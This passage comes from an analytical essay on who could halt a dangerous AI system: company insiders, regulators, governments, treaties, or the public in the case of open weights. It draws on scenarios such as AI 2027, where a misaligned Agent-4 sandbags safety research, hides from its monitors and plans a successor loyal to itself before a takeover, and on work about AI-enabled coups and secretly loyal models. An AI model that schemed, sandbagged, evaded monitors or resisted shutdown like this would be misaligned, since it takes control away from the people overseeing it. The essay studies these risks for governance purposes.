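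Both *R* and *W* can change. An employee who keeps quiet about an incident lengthens *R*. A duty to report incidents shortens it, as does a law that lets an official order a halt without a new vote. Better monitoring lengthens *W* because the first evidence appears sooner.

Nobody knows *W* in advance, so we have to weigh the possibilities. In the invented country described earlier, a shift of one percent of voters lowered the chance of a halt by 2 points when a halt needed a law, and by 0.1 points when only the company's staff could act in time. The figures for insiders were 0.1 and 3. If *p* is the chance that the window is long enough for a law, the expected effects are

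voters: 2*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

insiders: 0.1*p* + 3(1 − *p*).

With these figures, the two are equal when *p* is about 60%, so someone who thinks a long window is 55% likely should still worry slightly more about insiders.

### A vote of six to four

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario with a very short window. An American company called OpenBrain hands more and more of its research to its own AIs. By September 2027, it runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, which make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company.

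Very few people know what OpenBrain's best models can do. The company told only the team involved, company leaders, security staff and a few dozen US officials about an earlier model, Agent-2, though Chinese spies also knew. In the spring it also pushed out some employees who sympathised with AI safety because it feared they would talk to the press. Such removals change the mix of opinions among insiders even if nobody changes their mind. If 5 of 100 insiders are successionists and the company removes 40 of the people most worried about AI, the successionists' share rises from 5% to more than 8%.

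In September, an older model that monitors Agent-4 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's thinking improves its work on some safety research, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover. The safety team asks the company to suspend Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

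In October somebody leaks the safety team's memo to *The New York Times*, and the public hears about Agent-4 for the first time. People already disliked AI, and the backlash is enormous. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House responds by creating an Oversight Committee of government representatives and OpenBrain's leaders. It considers replacing the company's chief executive but backs down after intense staff protests, much as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

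The committee hears from researchers who want to stop using Agent-4 and from colleagues who think the evidence is inconclusive. The story splits into two endings here.

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick repairs that remove the warning signs but not the problem. By November, Agent-4 has designed Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4. China offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause, and most Americans favour negotiating, but the president refuses because the United States is winning. According to *AI 2027*, December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. In 2030, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

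In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its own fears. It stops Agent-4's copies from sharing a memory and brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question the copies separately and catch them contradicting one another. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds more transparent models. But a committee of executives and officials still controls the technology, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028, seven months before voters can choose a new president.

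The window in this story lasts about three months, from September to December, and the public knows about the danger for only the last two. Congress has time to send subpoenas but hardly enough to pass and enforce a law. The votes of two committee members determine which ending happens.

None of the people who vote to continue has to be a successionist. They are afraid of China and not convinced by the evidence.

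Public opinion does help save humanity in the second ending. It does this within weeks, without any new law, by frightening the people who decide. The response-window test therefore needs a qualification, since public pressure can work much faster than legislation. But the public is just as angry in the first ending, and there the committee votes the other way, so this kind of pressure works only if the insiders choose to give in to it.

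The backlash also depends on the insider who leaks the memo. Earlier in the story, Chinese spies use another insider's administrator credentials to steal Agent-2's weights in under two hours. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether that employee is friendly to China, coerced or unaware. An approval rule might stop a willing thief, but it offers less protection when someone else uses an honest employee's credentials.

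### Where the fast scenario could be wrong

Many people doubt that AI will advance this quickly, and *AI 2027* itself expresses a lot of uncertainty. The most likely year in its forecast was 2027, but the median dates were later, and a July 2025 update moved the median back another year and a half. Kokotajlo and colleagues also thought AI could plausibly take five times as long to go from research engineer to surpassing humans at everything. If the response window stretched in proportion, it would last about 15 months instead of three, which would make an emergency law possible.

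Another objection is that the chance to stop Agent-4 might already have passed before the vote. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and is far more capable than its monitors, so it is odd that a committee can simply switch it off. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a later scenario on the AI Futures blog, considers an Agent-4 that resists. It also gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind, which looked more realistic by early 2026. With three companies so close, a single committee could stop only one of the dangerous models.

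A scenario is also weak evidence about who would decide, because its writers choose who decides. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which makes their story better informed than most. But they first wrote the ending in which the committee continues, then added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises. The story shows that a small group could decide the outcome within weeks, but not how likely that is.

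Governments might also choose a slower path. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out what Kokotajlo's team thinks should happen. In this plan, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway AI self-improvement, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Such an agreement would give the public many years to respond to later dangers, but the public would have to want it before the fast phase began.

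### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route to a similar result, in which no AI has to escape or seize power and each one may do exactly what its user asks. Jan Kulveit also wrote the essay on why successionism spreads, but this argument does not depend on anyone being a successionist.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people because they need people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread through. People also influence these systems explicitly, through voting and boycotts, but Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit pressure from being needed may matter more. We have never seen a society without that dependence, so we may not notice how much we benefit from it. Their argument then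 follows what happens as AI replaces people in each area.

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, easier to copy and less regulated. Those that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes AI even more necessary.
2. Workers lose income and therefore lose influence as customers. Labour receives about 60% of US national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so today's companies have good reason to make what ordinary people want. As wages shrink, more production goes to whoever controls the AIs, and eventually perhaps to the AIs' own needs.
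3. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so they have less reason to invest in their citizens. AI also does more of the work of officials, police and soldiers. A human soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that depends on human soldiers has to take that into account.
4. AIs write more of what people read and watch, and become their friends and advisers. Until now, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. An ideology that AIs can spread by themselves no longer has that limit.

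The changes also reinforce each other. Companies can use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs by paying them an income, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

Workers lose bargaining power as human labour's share of a country's output falls. If labour accounts for 60% of output, a strike by a tenth of workers puts roughly 6% of output at risk. If labour accounts for 5%, the same strike threatens only half a percent, which the government could ignore.

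Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder case, people might stay rich and comfortable but lose any say in where the growing AI economy goes. In the worse case, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs. The milder case could look like success for a long time, which is one reason people might accept it.

Mass acceptance matters in this scenario because AI would replace humans through millions of decisions to buy from an automated company, rely on an AI adviser or vote for a government that automates its army. No single insider could bring this about by stealing a model's weights, and no committee could prevent it by voting to stop one model. An AI company's approval rules don't govern these decisions. A public that didn't want to be replaced could still tax AI labour or keep humans in the police and the courts, but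 only while its votes had influence. Resignation would do as much harm as enthusiasm, since either would lead people not to act in time.

However, rejecting replacement might not be enough to prevent it. A factory owner horrified by the idea of AI running the world may still automate, because otherwise her competitors will put her out of business. A country that fears its rivals may do the same. Public opinion therefore matters mainly if it produces rules that bind everyone.

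### Where the slow scenario could be wrong

*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who lose their jobs can respond by voting long before they become economically irrelevant. Dozens of American towns restricted data centres in 2026 over electricity bills and noise, and mass unemployment would presumably make people angrier. But refusing a data centre doesn't stop a town's employers from using AI.

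Kulveit and colleagues respond to the objection that people would notice and organise by arguing that economic, cultural and political pressures would weaken the institutions people needed to respond. This is plausible late in the process but less convincing at the start, when workers still earn most of the income and staff the whole state.

Their best historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. But Norway was an established democracy when it became an oil exporter, and it remained one, so rules and habits that exist before the money arrives can evidently survive it. The comparison with AI is imperfect both as a warning and as reassurance, because even the least democratic oil state needed human soldiers and officials.

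AI might also help people defend their influence. A loyal AI adviser could warn a voter that a bill would weaken her rights, or help a union negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI with its user is not enough, because every user may still have a reason to automate. But aligned AI might make a collective response much easier to organise.

In this scenario, the public could have decades to respond, much longer than it needs to pass a law. But it could still act too late, because there may be no clear point at which to start. People who learn of a leaked memo about a deceptive model can see that something has to be done now, whereas they wouldn't conclude that from a fall in wages' share of national income from 60% to 58%.

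### Eighteen months for one state law

A real law gives some idea of how long the public's response can take. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for developers of frontier models, in June 2025. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 18 months later. According to the figures from METR that *AI 2027* cites, the length of coding task that AI can complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. At the faster rate, 18 months contain 4.5 doublings, and

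2^4.5 ≈ 23.

If, when the legislature voted, AI could do tasks that take a skilled person one hour, it would be able to do tasks that take about 23 hours by the time the law took effect.

| Delay | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days, from OpenAI's admission to a Senate inquiry | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 18 months, from the vote on the RAISE Act to its start | 23-fold | 6-fold |
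| 28 months, from the alarm of September 2026 to the end of Trump's term | 128-fold | 16-fold |

The legislators were therefore writing rules for systems much weaker than the ones the rules will cover. This doesn't show that the law comes too late. The length of the tasks a system can complete is a poor measure of how dangerous it is, and nobody knows at what length, if any, a model could resist being switched off. The trend could also slow before models reach that point.

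New York could respond to an emergency faster than this example suggests, because a legislature that was frightened enough could pass a bill in days. Here the legislature was not reacting to a model that was trying to escape, and the delay gave companies time to prepare. The law that looks slow for the AI of 2025 will also already be in place for any incident in 2027, which is how the public can still have an influence when there is little time to act.

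### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

The window would be shortest if AI improved itself in a loop, with each model helping to build a better one sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece. A model that leads a task also doesn't necessarily make the whole company much faster.

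Outsiders have been sceptical of similar evidence. METR (2026) found that a February Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and question framing. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The 26% figure comes from a different document, but this criticism is a good reason to want an outside check on that figure too.

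Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to calculate whether the loop can sustain itself. By "self-sustaining" they mean that AI progress keeps accelerating even if companies add no more researchers or computing power. Suppose a company's algorithms become 1% more efficient. This affects the pace of further improvements in two ways. It can directly make new ideas harder or easier to find, and it produces better AI, which helps with the research. Progress accelerates by itself if the two effects together raise the rate of improvement by more than 1%:

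*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Here *a* is the direct effect, *b* is the percentage by which 1% more capable AI speeds up discovery, and *c* is the percentage by which 1% better algorithms make AI more capable. If *a* were 0.4, *b* × *c* would have to exceed 0.6 for the total to exceed 1. If the total is below 1, each improvement speeds up the next by too little to keep progress from slowing.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by roughly 9% since coding agents launched. By this estimate, AI progress is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, but the figure has been rising.

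The 9% is based on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. If they overestimate that help, the feedback loop is weaker than it appears. Progress can also be fast without being self-sustaining, because companies keep buying chips and hiring people. A result below 15% is evidence against a self-sustaining explosion, but much weaker evidence that the public will have years to respond.

The loop might stall even if it did pass the threshold, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. According to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. AI might also be good at some parts of research and poor at others, and then the slow parts would hold everything back after a short spurt.

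The same paper raises the possibility that AI could improve very quickly at narrow tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, while its effect on the wider economy grew slowly. Insiders would see the acceleration every day, but most people would notice little difference in their own lives. If the narrow skills included hacking, the danger could grow quickly with few outside signs, and the public would have less time to respond.

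### Fewer people, each with more influence

Automation also matters because it reduces the number of people who take part in each decision, and it would do so even if AI progress were only moderately fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures sketched by Anthropic. In the one Anthropic believes it is heading for, people still choose the direction, but a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If the same decisions passed from 10,000 people to 100, each person would on average have 100 times as much influence over them.

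Human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives the company an incentive to have people check less of the code. People still make the main choices, though. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that users typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. But a sympathiser who wanted to help an AI would find it useful to be one of the few people choosing what it did.

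A change in insiders' opinions also matters more when the team is smaller. The table again covers the case where opinions are independent, all sympathisers act and there is no approval rule.

| People with access | At least one sympathiser if 5% sympathise | At least one if 6% sympathise | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.8% | 0.4 points |
| 20 | 64.2% | 71.0% | 6.8 points |
| 10 | 40.1% | 46.1% | 6.0 points |

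The shift adds about 17 times as much risk in a team of 20 as in a team of 100. The smaller team is still much safer overall, but it has fewer independent people to approve requests and fewer colleagues who might notice and report a problem.

But automation reduces what employees can achieve together. If AI did most of the work, a mass threat to resign, like the one that made OpenAI's board back down in 2023, would put much less pressure on a company. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can push out employees with suspect views because losing them is "only somewhat costly". Employees who wanted a halt would lose their best way to force one, though a single person with the right password would still have leverage.

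Even that person's influence might not last. Once the remaining staff no longer understand what the AIs are doing, they can approve or refuse requests without knowing what they have decided. After the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain's safety researchers keep writing urgent memos, which the company ignores.

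## How the answer changes with who has the power to halt

Law and ownership determine who can order a halt to a dangerous AI system, and how long they have to do so depends on the speed of AI progress. Today the company that built the model usually has this power. A regulator, a president or two governments acting together could have it instead, but nobody can halt a model once a company has published the model's weights.

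If the state gets the power to halt a model, that power passes to the officials whose jobs let them use it, not to the public. Those officials are insiders too, though some answer to voters much more directly than others.

Two hypothetical changes of opinion make these arrangements easier to compare. In the first, the share of insiders who are sympathisers rises from zero to 5%. In the second, public support for a halt falls by 20 points. If 20% of respondents to Politico's September poll had switched from supporting a pause to opposing it, support would have fallen from 48% to 28% and opposition would have risen from 31% to 51%.

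### Companies that stop their own models

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September after weeks of public alarm, leaves the power to halt with the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Staff monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure it doesn't get into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

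The companies have no common auditor or standard test. On 3 December they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. None of these commitments requires them to stop a model that fails an audit. The accord allows for its measures to become law eventually, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

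The industry might also write its own rules. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the administration's new Super Intelligence Force and may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation. American stockbrokers have had one for decades, and it can expel a broker from the business. But it works under a government regulator with legal powers of its own, and AI companies have no such regulator.

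Some companies have gone further by letting outsiders work inside them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed "embedded evaluators", outside teams with much the same access as employees, who check whether a company keeps its safety promises and report incidents. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six people from METR now have office space at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access as its risk assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

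Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it has given them. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, and the government behind them can order it to change. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Such ties make evaluators less independent, just as they make approvers from a single team less independent.

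Money may also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, puts Anthropic's payments to its evaluator Accenture at $1 billion over five years. If that is right, the average of $200 million a year is well under 1% of Accenture's revenue but could be most of the income of the team that does the work.

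Evaluators can't halt a model, but they make it harder for a company's staff to hide a reason for halting it.

Executives can act quickly when they want to. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company's executives can also reverse them.

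In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That decision would depend on what a few people believe. If 5% of a company's insiders sympathised with AI replacing humans, approval rules would keep most of them from releasing the model's weights. A sympathiser among the executives who decide on a halt, or on the internal team that decides which warnings reach them, would be much harder to contain.

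A 20-point fall in public support would change little at first, because voters have no say in the decision. Over months, it would weaken the threat of legislation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and that a race among companies with no outside restraint is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

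### Regulators that can order a stop

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, shows how a company's promise could gradually turn into a legal duty. Developers would pause when tests found dangerous abilities in a model and resume only once it met safety thresholds. In the loosest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In stricter versions, developers agree in advance to pause together, or one auditor tests all their models and everyone pauses if any model fails. The strictest version makes the tests and the pause a legal requirement, so the public would have to get the law passed before an emergency.

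The European Union already has part of such a law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. If a model seems to pose a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can evaluate it and then ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

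If the Commission votes on a decision, 14 of its 27 members can pass it, and an appeal to the EU's courts doesn't automatically suspend it. Voters influence the Commission only indirectly, by electing the European Parliament every five years, next in 2029. The Parliament approves the Commission and can dismiss it by a two-thirds vote. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is also limited to the European market. It could take a model away from customers in Paris, but the developer might still be training it in California. A model can do harm before it is released, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

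American states have weaker tools. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills. They mainly set what large developers must disclose, and they don't create an agency that can switch a model off. The California and New York measures apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. A state can also sue, as California has sued OpenAI, but that lawsuit came long after the attack.

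Even these laws may not last. The *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) proposes overriding state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy. Congress had not enacted the framework when AGORA collected the text in July.

The plan in Amodei's November essay would give American regulators much more power than the Commission has. According to Diario TI's summary, they could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use a new one internally. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much more capable model work on its successors, except on safety. A regulator with these powers could have stopped the model behind the July attack, even though that model had no customers. The essay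 leaves the thresholds for blocking a model to a qualified agency and proposes no figures, so it is hard to tell how often the agency would use its power.

Some critics want voters to settle more of this in advance. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Representative Greg Casar wrote in reply, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban leaves less to the judgement of a regulator, who might be a sympathiser or timid. Amodei's plan leaves room for tougher rules, since he wants federal law to be a minimum. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* confirms that Amodei opposes broadly overriding the states.

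The effect of a fall in public support depends on whether the law has passed. Suppose that 62 senators support a bill to create such a regulator, and that the bill loses one senator for every five points that public support falls. After a 20-point fall, it has 58 supporters and fails, because it needs 60. If the bill had already become law, the same fall would increase its opponents from 38 senators to 42, but the law would stand because repealing it would also take 60 votes.

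A president hostile to the law could still appoint a regulator who never uses it, so public support continues to matter after the law passes, though its effect is smaller and slower.

If 5% of insiders were sympathisers, they would do the most harm by hiding information from the regulator, which can't halt a model over behaviour it doesn't know about. Independent testing would help, because a sympathiser would then have to fool people outside the company as well. The regulator's own staff would need approval rules too.

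### Governments that command the model

A government can also take the power to halt an AI system without owning the company. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it directs agencies to ensure that nobody, "commercial or otherwise", can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on.

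The rule exists because an army can't fight with equipment that its supplier may switch off. It also protects against a rogue employee or a foreign saboteur. But it adds one more party that can block a halt, because the company could need the government's consent to shut down the military's version if the model turned out to be misaligned.

If the government ran the whole project, the president could presumably order a halt alone and within minutes. Voters could influence that decision through presidential elections, the next of which is in 2028, and through Congress, which can refuse funding or impeach the president. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump has also said the Super Intelligence Force will reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. These groups will be able to give advice, but a president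 who can't run again has little electoral reason to take it.

Under this arrangement a 20-point fall would matter a great deal just before an election and very little just after one. The effect of sympathy among insiders depends on how many people share control. If 100 people shared it and five were sympathisers, the other 95 could outvote them. If one of the 100, picked at random, had sole control, there would be a 5% chance that she was a sympathiser, and nobody could outvote her.

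### When power narrows to a few people

The people in command might also use AI to escape voters' control. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They think this could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

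Davidson and colleagues point out in their summary of *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. They then suppose that AI surpasses the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. A leader with that AI could replace the people who might have refused.

They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could have an AI workforce built to be loyal to him rather than to the law or his institution. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so that the army or the civil service would be using software that served somebody else. Or senior people in a company or government could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to gain power until a coup was possible.

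One reply is that the need for secrecy and the checks inside a state make all this much harder than it sounds. A plotter would have to hide the plan from the engineers who train the model, the officials who buy it and the officers who use it, any of whom could talk. Courts, legislatures and rival agencies would still exist, and many people in them would have their own reasons to resist. The model's secret loyalty would also have to go undetected in tests by a government that knew to look for one.

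This reply is convincing as long as the plot needs many people. It weakens as AI takes over their work, because a leader doesn't have to tell an engineer about the plot if an AI does the engineering. So the checks are strongest now, and a country that wanted to rely on them would have to keep enough people in these jobs. Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards with a similar purpose. They recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share those systems with several independent parties, and that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

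A coup leader needn't be a successionist, and may be horrified at the thought of a machine ruling in his place. But in a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argues that he would make an AI takeover much easier, because he would have to trust his AIs to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to keep them under control. If the AIs were misaligned, only he would have the authority to halt them, and he would need them to keep running more than anyone else would.

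Before a coup, public opinion can influence every soldier and official who might refuse an order. After a successful coup, a 20-point change in public support for a halt would have almost no effect, and the same is true of most insiders' views.

### Two governments that stop together

A treaty would deal with the fear that one country's halt only helps its rival. Amodei's September essay ends by calling for the United States and other democracies to seek such coordination with authoritarian governments, so far as they can verify it. The two leading countries have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, but it doesn't oblige either to stop anything.

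Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems eager to go further. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the US ahead.

Under a treaty, both governments would have to order their own companies to stop. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which can be much faster to get than agreement between governments. Formal talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1958 and a limited ban was signed in 1963, but the Senate consented within two months of the signing. Soviet voters had no more say in the agreement than Chinese voters would have now.

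A fall in American support for a halt would therefore affect both countries. Neither wants to stop alone, so each has less reason to keep to the agreement when the other's commitment seems weak. A treaty may also be easier to undo than a law. In 2002 President George W. Bush took the United States out of a treaty on missile defence after six months' notice and without a vote in Congress.

Insiders who accept AI replacing humans would have more places to do harm under a treaty, because it would depend on insiders in at least two countries. One of these sympathisers could help hide a training run from inspectors or pass a model's weights to a country that hadn't signed. If 5% of insiders on both sides were sympathisers, the treaty would need inspectors who could measure what data centres were doing without relying on staff reports.

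### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. This has benefits, as Hugging Face found when it used such a model to investigate the July attack. But the developer can't recall the copies. Even if it stops offering the model, everyone else with a copy still has to decide whether to stop too.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a government halted a closed model because of its abilities, a model with similar abilities might be free to download within months. That model would not necessarily be misaligned in the same way, and the lag could grow if developers became more reluctant to publish. Still, four months is much less time than New York took to bring its law into force.

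Persuading people to delete a published model would almost certainly fail. If 1,000 people had copies and each was 99% likely to delete hers, the chance that all of them would do so is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten copies would survive. If willingness to delete fell by 20 points, from 90% to 70%, the survivors would increase from 100 to 300, which is worse but hardly changes the answer to whether the model is gone.

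Large models need expensive hardware, however, so a government could order data centres to stop running the model, which would leave the surviving copies with fewer places to run. The staff of those data centres would each have a little power to halt the model. A misaligned system that had learned to spread across ordinary machines would be much harder to stop this way.

The remaining measures would seriously harm everyone. RAND's 2025 analysis of technical options against a rogue AI covers shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. Without the internet, people would lose card payments, much of their communication and many of the systems that hospitals and shops depend on. A pulse strong enough to destroy computers could also destroy the power grid.

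Withdrawing a chatbot affects the people who use it. Shutting down the internet would affect nearly everyone, including people who had never used AI, and thousands of network operators would have to carry it out. A government could order a shutdown without asking voters, but it could hardly sustain one for weeks against their will. A 20-point fall in public support could lead the government to end the shutdown too early or never start it.

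Once the weights are published, it would make almost no difference if 5% of the developer's staff were sympathisers. They could matter earlier, when the company was deciding whether to publish. A sympathiser could argue openly for publication, as many people do for reasons unrelated to successionism, and wouldn't have to steal anything.

### The decisive population under each arrangement

Every entry in the middle column below is a judgement based on the rules and examples above. Nobody has measured how a change in either group's opinion affects a halt.

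| Arrangement | Decisive population (judgement) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company governs itself | Insiders, above all executives | They can stop or restart a model in days, and no voter has a say |
| A regulator can stop a model | The public until the law passes, then insiders in the agency and the company | Lost support can defeat a bill but seldom repeals a law, and the agency can act only on what it learns |
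| A government commands the model | The few insiders at the top, except near an election | One person may be able to order or refuse a halt, and voters must wait to replace her |
| States bind each other by treaty | The public in democracies until the treaty is in force, then leaders and inspectors | Leaders need political support to agree and can later withdraw, while a hidden project can defeat the treaty |
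| The weights are openly released | Insiders until publication, then the public | Nobody can recall the copies, and the remaining measures would disrupt everyone's life |
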